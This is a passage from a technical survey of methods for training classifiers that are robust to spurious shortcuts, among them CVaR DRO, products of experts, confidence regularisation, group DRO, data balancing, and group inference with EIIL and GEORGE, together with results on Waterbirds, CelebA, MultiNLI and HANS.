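$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha) = \max_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

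The maximum comes from giving each of the $\alpha n$ highest-loss examples a weight of $1/(\alpha n)$ and ignoring the rest. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the Waterbirds loss is the average over the 959 images with the highest current loss. Finding these exactly would require a pass over the whole training set at every step. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) developed algorithms whose number of gradient calculations does not grow with the size of the training set. Liu and colleagues adapted their implementation, which upweights the highest-loss examples in each minibatch.

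CVaR DRO improved on ERM by much less than Just Train Twice did. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments.

In principle, the method protects any group that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the training data, because no such group can have a higher average loss than the hardest $\alpha$ of all examples. But the best $\alpha$ for the Waterbirds dataset was 0.2, and waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the data. This group can have a very high loss while the average over the hardest fifth of the images stays low.

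Liu and colleagues also tracked which examples CVaR DRO selected during training:

- On Waterbirds, the worst group made up between 1% and 10% of the selected images, compared with 19% of the fixed error set. At times, CVaR DRO selected as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.
- On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the selected images than of the error set. But with an $\alpha$ of 0.00852, the selection was so small that it included only 13% of them, compared with nearly 95% for Just Train Twice.
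- On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the selected pairs fell steadily.

The changes on Waterbirds are what one would expect if the network memorises the selected images. Once memorised, these images lose their extra weight, as they do with focal loss, whereas images in a fixed error set keep it.

To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues changed Just Train Twice to update the error set during training. They trained the weak model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs, used its errors to start training the main model, and then replaced the error set with the main model's errors every $K$ epochs. They retuned the settings for each $K$.

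| Epochs between updates, $K$ | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| Never (standard method) | 86.7% | 93.3% |

On Waterbirds, updating the error set every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy. Updating it every 30 epochs matched the standard method, which keeps the set fixed, and updating it every 50 epochs did slightly better. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the set fixed appears critical, at least on this dataset, but their results show harm only from the more frequent updates. The result for $K = 50$ may be weak evidence about the effect of updating, because they selected the main model from the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. If that epoch came before the first update, the selected model had trained only with a fixed error set.

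## Training on the residual: products of experts

Weighting reduces the weak model's prediction to one number per example. Residual fitting uses the whole prediction, with its probability for every label, and trains the main model to supply what is missing from it. The version that He and colleagues developed in 2019 has four steps:

1. Train the weak model, then freeze its parameters.
2. For each training example, add the weak model's logits to the main model's. Logits are the raw scores, one per label, that a network converts into probabilities.
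3. Compute the cross-entropy of the combined prediction, and update only the main model.
4. At test time, drop the weak model and use the main model alone.

If $w_y$ and $m_y$ are the two models' logits for label $y$, the combined prediction is

$$p_{\text{comb}}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_y + m_y}}{\sum_k e^{w_k + m_k}} \propto p_{\text{weak}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)$$

Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so researchers also call the combination a product of experts.

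### Why this can isolate the core feature

Let $s$ be the shortcut and $c$ the core feature, and suppose they are independent given the label. In Waterbirds, this means that once you know a picture shows a waterbird, the background tells you nothing more about what the bird looks like. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use this assumption to justify the product. Bayes' rule gives

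$$p(y \mid s, c) \propto p(y \mid c)\, p(s \mid y, c) = p(y \mid c)\, p(s \mid y) \propto \frac{p(y \mid s)\, p(y \mid c)}{p(y)}$$

The middle equality uses independence, and the last step applies Bayes' rule again to $p(s \mid y)$. The full prediction is therefore proportional to the product of the two separate predictions, divided by the label's base rate $p(y)$.

Suppose the weak model has learned exactly $p(y \mid s)$. The combined prediction minimizes the average loss when it equals $p(y \mid s, c)$, which requires the main model to supply $p(y \mid c)/p(y)$. If the labels are equally common, that is the prediction from the core feature alone.

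For example, suppose two labels are equally common and the background indicates the correct one 95% of the time, giving odds of 19 to 1. If the main model also relied on the background, the combined odds from the background would be $19 \times 19 = 361$ to 1. Those odds would be accurate if the background were wrong in one picture in 362, but it is wrong in one in 20. This overconfidence raises the loss, so training reduces the main model's reliance on the background. The argument assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a large network can also lower its training loss by memorising examples.

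The base rate matters when some labels are more common than others. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, and the weak model's predictions already reflect this imbalance. The main model therefore learns to treat the two labels as equally common, and multiplying its odds by the base rate restores the original balance. Clark and colleagues leave the base rate out, partly because the labels in MultiNLI are balanced and partly because they want to remove it in some of their other tasks.

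### What the gradient does

With two labels, one logit per model is enough. Let positive values of $m$ and $w$ favour the correct label, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss on an example and its gradient are

$$L = -\log \sigma(m + w), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \sigma(m + w) - 1$$

At $m = 0$ the main model gives the correct label a probability of 50%. If the weak model is confidently right ($w = 4$, a probability of 98%), the gradient is −0.018 and the example has almost no influence. If the weak model also gives the correct label 50% ($w = 0$), the gradient is −0.5, as in ordinary training. If it is confidently wrong ($w = -4$), the gradient is −0.982. Sanh and colleagues checked that MultiNLI contains examples of all three kinds for their weak model.

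Weighting an example by $1 - p_{\text{weak}}$ gives the gradient $(1-\sigma(w))(\sigma(m)-1)$ instead.

| Main model's $m$ | Weak model's $w$ | Gradient, residual fitting | Gradient, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.250 |
| 0 | −4 | −0.982 | −0.491 |
| 5 | −4 | −0.269 | −0.007 |
| −5 | 4 | −0.731 | −0.018 |

While the main model gives each label a probability of about 50%, the two methods' gradients differ only by a factor of two, so both methods give examples the same relative influence. The gradients diverge as the main model learns. At $m = 5$, the main model gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and the gradient under weighting is close to zero. Under residual fitting, the weak model's error pulls the combined probability down to 73%, so the gradient is about 40 times as large and $m$ keeps rising. This helps on a conflicting example,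 but it also makes the main model fit the wrong label for longer when an example is mislabelled.

In the last row, the main model is badly wrong on an aligned example, perhaps because it has started to predict against the shortcut. Residual fitting corrects this error strongly, while weighting hardly corrects it.

With three or more labels, residual fitting can also change which labels the main model learns to avoid. Clark and colleagues tested this by adding to each MultiNLI hypothesis a token that named the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one of the three labels. Their weak model received only this token and assigned the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, which made the example weights almost uniform. Weighting raised accuracy on data with random tokens from 68.1% to 70.4%, while the product reached 77.3%. A model trained with random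 tokens scored 78.9%. The product works because the weak model has already ruled out the named label, so the main model gains little by learning the same rule.

Deleting every example that the weak model gets right is a cruder approach. When He and colleagues did this with the hypothesis-only weak model, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI was 65.5%, compared with 84.3% for residual fitting and 84.5% for ordinary training. Residual fitting needs a capable main model, however. With a weak model that ignored word order, residual fitting lowered BERT's accuracy by 2.4 points, but it lowered an older network's accuracy from 72.2% to 56.3%. The older network also ignores word order, so it had little left to learn beyond what the weak model had already learned.

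### When independence fails

The main model can sometimes detect when the shortcut is unreliable, which violates the independence assumption. Clark and colleagues built such a case by adding two tokens to each MultiNLI hypothesis, one at the start and one at the end. In 80% of examples, the first token indicated the correct label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, it was random. The second token marked which group the example belonged to. The weak model received only the first token.

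Averaged over both kinds of example, the opening token is right about 79% of the time, so a weak model without access to the flag is overconfident when the token is random. The main model has access to the flag and learned to cancel the weak model's prediction in those cases. Used alone, it gave the label named by a random token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% it would have given by ignoring the token. The opposite error should occur on the other examples, where the weak model is underconfident and training pushes the main model to add evidence from the shortcut.

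Their remedy, the learned-mixin, has the main model set the weak model's influence for each example:

$$p_{\text{comb}} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\log p_{\text{main}} + g(x)\,\log p_{\text{weak}}\big), \qquad g(x) \ge 0$$

On the flagged data, $g$ was close to 0 when the token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The main model then assigned 34.5% probability to the label named by a random token, which is close to the ideal.

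The danger is that $g$ falls to zero everywhere, which turns the method back into ordinary training. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty on the entropy of $\operatorname{softmax}(g(x)\log p_{\text{weak}})$, which is high when the weak model's contribution is nearly uniform. They compared the methods on their artificial data, on HANS and on two question-answering tests:

- Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences to the passages of SQuAD, a dataset in which a model finds the answer to a question in a text. The weak model chose sentences that shared words with the question.
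- VQA-CP asks questions about pictures, and the most common answers differ between training and test data. For questions beginning "What sport", the usual answer changes from tennis to skiing. The weak model saw only the type of question.

The SQuAD row gives F1 scores, and the others give accuracy. HANS results are for BERT.

| Test data | ERM | Weighting | Product of experts | Learned-mixin with penalty |
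|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, token names the label | 69.4 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| MultiNLI, token rules out a label | 68.1 | 70.4 | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| MultiNLI, token with flag | 63.2 | 69.8 | 71.9 | 75.8 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.5 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| VQA-CP | 39.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 52.1 |

The results in the last column are optimistic because Clark and colleagues chose the size of the penalty using the test sets. The values they chose ranged from 0.005 to 2.0, so there is no obvious default. The penalty also lowered F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions from 80.6 to 75.9. Of the two simpler methods, the product did better on SQuAD and weighting slightly better on HANS, where results varied a lot between runs.

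Residual fitting also fails when the weak model has learned part of the core feature, because the main model then ignores that part or even predicts against it. BERT did this when Sanh and colleagues trained it with their largest weak model.

### Results without a known shortcut

Sanh and colleagues used residual fitting with a small general-purpose language model as the weak model. They also tried a mixed loss, which adds the main model's own cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3:

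$$L = L_{\text{product}} + 0.3\, L_{\text{main}}$$

The extra term rewards the main model for being right on its own, including on examples the weak model already gets right. The table gives accuracy after training BERT on MultiNLI, averaged over six runs. The last column is the mean of the two HANS columns, which cover equal numbers of sentence pairs.

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, overall |
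|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| Product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| Mixed loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |

Accuracy on HANS rises by almost 30 points on non-entailed pairs but falls by 17 points on entailed ones, so overall accuracy rises by only about 6 points. Part of the change comes from the model answering "not entailed" more often. The mixed loss keeps most of the overall gain and lowers MultiNLI accuracy by 1.2 points instead of 3.2. The difference between the two methods' overall HANS scores is small compared with the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was 6 to 8 points on non-entailed pairs.

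The same methods gave mixed results on SQuAD and FEVER. The table lists two versions of Adversarial SQuAD, one with misleading sentences selected to fool earlier models and one with misleading sentences selected without reference to any model. The symmetric FEVER test pairs each claim with different evidence so that the claim's wording does not reveal the label.

| Training | SQuAD (F1) | Adversarial, selected to fool models (F1) | Adversarial, model-independent (F1) | FEVER | FEVER, symmetric |
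|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 41.1 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 69.4% | 43.1% |
| ERM | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 | 85.6% | 55.1% |
| Product of experts | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| Mixed loss | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 | 85.3% | 57.9% |

On SQuAD, the product alone lowered scores on ordinary questions by 5.6 points and raised them on adversarial ones by at most 1. The mixed loss was better on all three SQuAD measures. Sanh and colleagues suspect that removing everything the weak model had learned hurt performance because some of it was useful for answering questions. On FEVER, the product improved results on the symmetric test more than the mixed loss did, but it lost 3.6 points on ordinary data, where the mixed loss lost almost nothing.

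They also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on other inference datasets. The product raised accuracy on SciTail, a set of science questions, from 69.7% to 74.1%. But it lowered accuracy on a diagnostic set from the GLUE benchmark from 55.3% to 49.3%, and on SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong from 81.2% to 78.1%. Better performance on HANS therefore does not imply better inference in general.

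### Results with a known shortcut

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, designed weak models for specific shortcuts. They trained the weak and main models together but stopped the weak model's loss from changing any parameters the two shared, because that loss would otherwise train the main model to use the shortcut.

For FEVER, their weak model saw only the claim. The product raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3% on the symmetric test and from 86.0% to 86.5% on ordinary data. The gain on the symmetric test is about twice what Sanh and colleagues got with a general-purpose weak model, and their method lost accuracy on ordinary data. A weak model restricted to the right shortcut leaves more of the task for the main model to learn.

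The method can be useless if the weak model relies on the wrong shortcut. When Karimi Mahabadi et al. used a hypothesis-only weak model on MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. In experiments by He et al., a hypothesis-only weak model had greatly improved BERT on some HANS pairs, so that improvement does not seem dependable. A weak model based on word overlap raised HANS accuracy to 66.3%, but hardly helped on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

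One can use both weak models by adding the logarithms of their predictions to the logarithm of the main model's prediction. This raised accuracy to 68.0% on HANS and from 77.6% to 78.6% on the hypothesis-only test. The sum counts evidence twice if two weak models learn the same shortcut, so the shortcuts should be reasonably distinct.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested weighting by $(1-p_{\text{weak}})^{\gamma}$ with $\gamma = 2$. This scored higher than the product of experts on HANS (69.3%) but not on the symmetric FEVER test (64.0%). As in the comparison by Clark and colleagues, the better method depended on the dataset.

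### Training both models together

The smaller and larger models that Clark and colleagues trained together in 2020 form what they call a mixed-capacity ensemble. To keep the two from learning the same information, they use the independence assumption as a constraint on training:

1. Each model turns the input into a short list of features.
2. For every minibatch, a simple classifier is fitted to each model's features, so that each model's prediction is the best its own features allow.
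3. The training loss multiplies the two predictions and accounts for the base rate.

If both sets of features contain the same evidence, the product counts that evidence twice and becomes overconfident. The classifiers cannot adjust to compensate, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the features, and it tends to remove the duplicated evidence from one of the models.

The table compares this with the same method without the constraint, and with a weak model designed for the shortcut. ImageNet Animals contains photographs in six classes, and its test images have misleading backgrounds. MultiNLI Hard contains the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

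| Test data | ERM | Joint, no constraint | Joint, with constraint | Known shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 57.7% | 59.1% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| MultiNLI Hard | 75.6% | 77.2% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| HANS | 61.0% | 64.3% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet Animals | 78.4% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 87.7% |

The constraint made a large difference only on VQA-CP, and it was slightly harmful on the animal photographs. Clark and colleagues think this is because the network fitted nearly all the training images, which leaves the small classifiers without a well-defined best solution. The joint VQA-CP scores depend on using the smaller model to rule out very unlikely answers. When that step was skipped, the scores were 66.1% with the constraint and 37.3% without it.

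On MultiNLI, joint training lowered ordinary accuracy by only 1 point. It took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for the large language models and twice as long for the image network.

### Keeping accuracy on ordinary data

A weak model that picks up several shortcuts reduces the influence of many examples, so the main model has less to learn from. Utama and colleagues gradually restore that influence by weakening the weak model's predictions during training. At step $t$ of $T$, they raise its probabilities to a power $\alpha_t$ and rescale them to sum to 1:

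$$p_{\text{weak}}^{(t)}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{weak}}(y)^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_k p_{\text{weak}}(k)^{\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}(1-a)$$

The power falls from 1 to a chosen value $a$ during training. If $a = 0$, the weak model's prediction becomes uniform by the end and training becomes ordinary, so the main model may start relying on the shortcut again. Utama and colleagues therefore recommend a value close to 1. With $a = 0.8$ and three labels, for example, a prediction of 95% falls to about 90% by the end.

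This annealing raised the product's accuracy on MultiNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered it on HANS from 68.5% to 66.8%. Sanh and colleagues point out that the mixed loss has a similar effect, because both methods bring the gradient closer to that of ordinary training.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, propose confidence regularisation, which keeps every example in use but lowers the confidence that the main model should have in it. They first train a teacher, a network of the same design as the main model, by ERM. If $\hat p$ is the teacher's prediction and $\beta$ the weak model's probability for the correct label, the main model learns to match

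$$S(\hat p, \beta)_j = \frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives three labels 98%, 1% and 1%. The target stays the same if $\beta$ is 0 and becomes about 44%, 28% and 28% if $\beta$ is 0.9. The order of the labels does not change, so the main model still learns the teacher's answer on aligned examples, but with less confidence. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) notes that the need for a trained teacher makes it hard to train everything in a single stage.

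Utama and colleagues used a weak model based on word overlap to raise BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, while its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. When they used a weak model trained on 2,000 examples instead, without designing it around a known shortcut, BERT scored 67.7% on HANS and 83.9% on MultiNLI. That MultiNLI score was about 3 points higher than with a product of experts.

Confidence regularisation's advantage is less clear when nearly all the benefit has to come from examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Utama and colleagues trained models on Quora question pairs and tested them on PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. F1 on the pairs with different meanings was 17.6 after ordinary training, 33.1 with confidence regularisation and 69.4 with the product. On ordinary Quora pairs with different meanings, the product lowered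 F1 from 92.9 to 87.7, while confidence regularisation lowered it only to 90.6. Confidence regularisation may do worse on PAWS partly because its teacher was trained on data with the same shortcut, and the teacher's wrong answers on examples that contradict the shortcut become targets for the main model.

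## Objectives that use group labels, known or inferred

A practitioner who has a group label for every training example does not need a weak model. They can train the main model to do well on its worst group, or change the mix of groups so that the shortcut no longer predicts the target label. If the group labels are missing, they can use a first model to guess each example's group and then apply the same objectives.

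### What group labels cost

To get group labels, someone has to identify the shortcut, and annotators then have to record its value for every training example. For CelebA, that means 162,770 extra judgements. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that annotators need to understand both the label and the shortcut clearly. Some labels are also hard to get, whatever the budget. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) notes that people may decline to disclose their gender or race, and that a medical diagnosis may cover subtypes that nobody has recorded.

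The group labels do not have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on CelebA without using the label for male. Instead, they defined 64 groups by combining hair colour with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, including glasses and smiling. Accuracy on the worst of the four true groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they trained with the true groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same settings.

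### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Since $L_g$ is an average within the group, a small group counts as much as a large one.

Training only on the current worst group would make the network jump from one group to another. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to 1, and repeat three steps:

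1. Compute each group's average loss $L_g$ on a minibatch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Update the network to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

The table works through the second step for Waterbirds with $\eta = 0.1$ and invented losses.

| Group | Loss | Weight under ERM | Starting weight | Multiplier | After one update | After 20 updates, same losses |
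|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.05 | 73.0% | 25% | 1.005 | 23.2% | 1.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.20 | 22.0% | 25% | 1.020 | 23.5% | 2.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.90 | 3.8% | 25% | 1.094 | 25.2% | 9.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.00 | 1.2% | 25% | 1.221 | 28.1% | 86.3% |

The ERM loss here is 0.14, while the group DRO objective is 2.00. A single update barely changes the group weights, but the multipliers compound, so a group whose loss stays the highest ends up with most of the weight. In real training, its loss would fall as its weight rose, and another group might then have the highest loss. The extra arithmetic adds less than 5% to the training time.

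### Regularisation and small groups

Group DRO has little effect once a network fits all its training data. Every group's loss is then close to zero, every multiplier is close to 1, and the ERM solution is already nearly optimal for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to keep the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by increasing the penalty on large parameter values (by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA) or by stopping training after one epoch for images and three for text. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

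| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, long training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone made ERM worse on the image datasets. When a network cannot fit all its training data, ERM fits the smallest groups worst. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, so early stopping was the only useful form of regularisation.

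Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. With group DRO and the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

On Waterbirds, the best value tested was $C = 2$. This adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training continues to favour the smaller group until its loss is 0.23 lower than the larger group's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$, the adjustment was too strong and the larger groups did worse. On CelebA, adjusting raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

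### Balancing the data

A simpler use of group labels is to give every group the same fixed weight. Sagawa and colleagues did this by sampling each group equally often, and compared the results with group DRO. Equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Groups that are harder to learn still have higher losses when all groups are weighted equally.

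Choosing better fixed weights may not solve this. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights gives the group DRO solution when the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate local minima, but neural network losses are not convex. In a constructed non-convex example with two data points, the best solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

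Idrissi and colleagues tested subsampling and reweighting, each applied to either classes or groups. Subsampling discards examples until every class or group is as small as the smallest one. Reweighting keeps every example but draws from each class or group equally often. They compared these four methods with ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO on four datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each five times, for a total of 7,000 training runs. They chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

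| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | no | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
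| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Small differences in this table mean little. MultiNLI's classes are almost the same size, so class subsampling removes only 309 of its 206,175 examples and should perform about as well as ERM. It scored 2.7 points lower, probably because of chance in the choice of settings and in training.

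Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as group reweighting and slightly below the 82.2% for group subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because its shortcut is mild. Only 7% of pairs contain a negation word, so the network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling by group would leave 9,126 pairs, about 4% of the data, and losing so many examples cancels the benefit of removing the shortcut.

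On Waterbirds, group subsampling left only 224 images, 56 from each group, but gave the best result. That may be enough images because the network had already learned a lot about photographs in pretraining. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that for a support vector machine, a linear classifier, cutting all groups to the same size can lower worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Such a classifier depends on the examples nearest its boundary, and a larger group tends to contain more extreme examples.

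Balancing by class does not weaken the shortcut. If half the Waterbirds images showed waterbirds, 95% of each kind of bird would still have its usual background. Balancing helps because the smallest group often belongs to the rarer class, so its share of the data grows. In CelebA, the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. Class subsampling, which Idrissi and colleagues advise against, has the same effect on these proportions but discards examples from small groups in the larger class. In Waterbirds, it would keep only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

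"Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy" recommends trying group subsampling first when group labels are available. One epoch took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO, so a practitioner can test more settings. Group subsampling also depends less on regularisation. When only weakly regularised models were allowed, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for group subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting.

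Recent results are consistent with this but cover fewer methods. Group DRO still outperformed Just Train Twice in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that upsampling and upweighting were unstable during training.

### Inferring groups from a first model

EIIL, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, aims to divide the training data into one environment where the shortcut is reliable and another where it is not. It has three steps:

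1. Train a reference model by ERM and freeze it.
2. Assign the examples to two environments so that the reference model's predictions relate to the labels as differently as possible in each.
3. Train a new model with an objective that uses the environments, such as group DRO or IRM.

For the second step, they multiply the reference model's outputs by a number $s$ and measure how much each environment's loss would change if $s$ moved away from 1:

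$$\max_{a} \left\| \frac{\partial}{\partial s}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i(e)\, \ell\big(s f(x_i), y_i\big) \right\|_{s=1}$$

Here $f$ is the reference model and $a_i(e)$ is the probability of assigning example $i$ to environment $e$. If $f$ relies on the shortcut, raising $s$ makes its predictions more confident, which lowers the loss on aligned examples and raises the loss on conflicting ones. These effects cancel when an environment mixes both kinds of example, so the objective is largest when the two kinds are in separate environments.

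On Waterbirds, EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. Average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Creager and colleagues got better results with partly trained reference models than with fully trained ones, probably because networks learn the background early.

Inferred environments can work better than given ones. On a noisy version of Colored MNIST, IRM reached 65.5% accuracy with the dataset's own environments and 68.4% with inferred ones. Both of the dataset's environments consist mostly of aligned examples, while EIIL can put the conflicting examples in a separate environment.

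EIIL has the same weak point as methods that use a weak model. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise below 10%, digit shape became a better predictor than colour, the reference model learned shape, and EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when they gave it a reference model built to use only colour.

### How this differs from upweighting errors

On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues assigned environments by a faster method, separating the reference model's errors from its correct predictions. Just Train Twice makes the same division but gives the errors a fixed weight. Group DRO adjusts the weight of the whole error group during training, lowering it if the model starts doing worse on the other group. IRM instead penalises the model if rescaling its outputs would improve its predictions in either environment.

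EIIL raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.6% to 67.0%, and group DRO with known groups reached 69.8%. But adapting the group weights does not make up for poorly inferred groups. If the error set consists mostly of toxic comments, as it did for Liu and colleagues, group DRO will balance toxic against non-toxic comments and may do little to reduce reliance on mentions of identity.

### Clustering

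A network's errors divide the data into only two parts. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look for more groups. They train a network by ERM and cluster the examples within each class by the outputs of its second-to-last layer. They then run group DRO with the clusters as groups. Their method, GEORGE, chooses the number of clusters automatically and needs no group labels, even for validation.

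Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 89.3% on CelebA with the true groups, so the clusters there were poor. One cluster contained most of the blond men, but they may have made up as little as 14% of it. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered the features of a large pretrained image network, that share rose to at least 93% and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. The pretrained features worked less well on the other datasets, so they are not always better.

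Clustering can also expose a problem that retraining does not fix. In a collection of skin lesion photographs, 48% of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an ordinary network scored 0.957 overall but 0.875 on images where doctors had needed a biopsy. The clusters revealed these harder images in 70% of trials, but training with GEORGE left the score on them almost unchanged, at 0.876.

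### Partly labelled groups

A small labelled sample can do more than help choose settings. Spread Spurious Attribute uses it to train a network that predicts the shortcut's value:

1. Train the predictor on the labelled examples and on its own confident predictions for unlabelled ones.
2. Set a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that the large groups do not dominate.
3. Use the predictor to label the rest of the training set, then train the main model with group DRO.

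Nam and colleagues used group labels for 993 of 182,637 photographs in CelebA and 4,123 of 288,637 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, and report worst-group accuracy similar to that of group DRO with every example labelled. So few labels may be enough because the shortcut is usually easy to learn.

Lokhande and colleagues avoid guessing people's gender or race because doing so may be unacceptable. Their method, Worst-off DRO, trains against whichever assignment of unlabelled examples to groups gives the highest loss. It allows only assignments in which each group's share is about the same as in the labelled sample. If the true assignment is among them, the training loss can never be lower than the true group DRO loss. The shares are reliable only if labels are missing at random, which is doubtful when members of one group are more likely to withhold them. A looser limit on the shares allows for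 this but makes the method more pessimistic.

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, use the group-labelled examples only to train the network's final layer, with group DRO. They train the rest of the network by ERM on other data. Restricting group DRO to the final layer leaves it fewer parameters with which to memorise a small group.

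### Which method to try first

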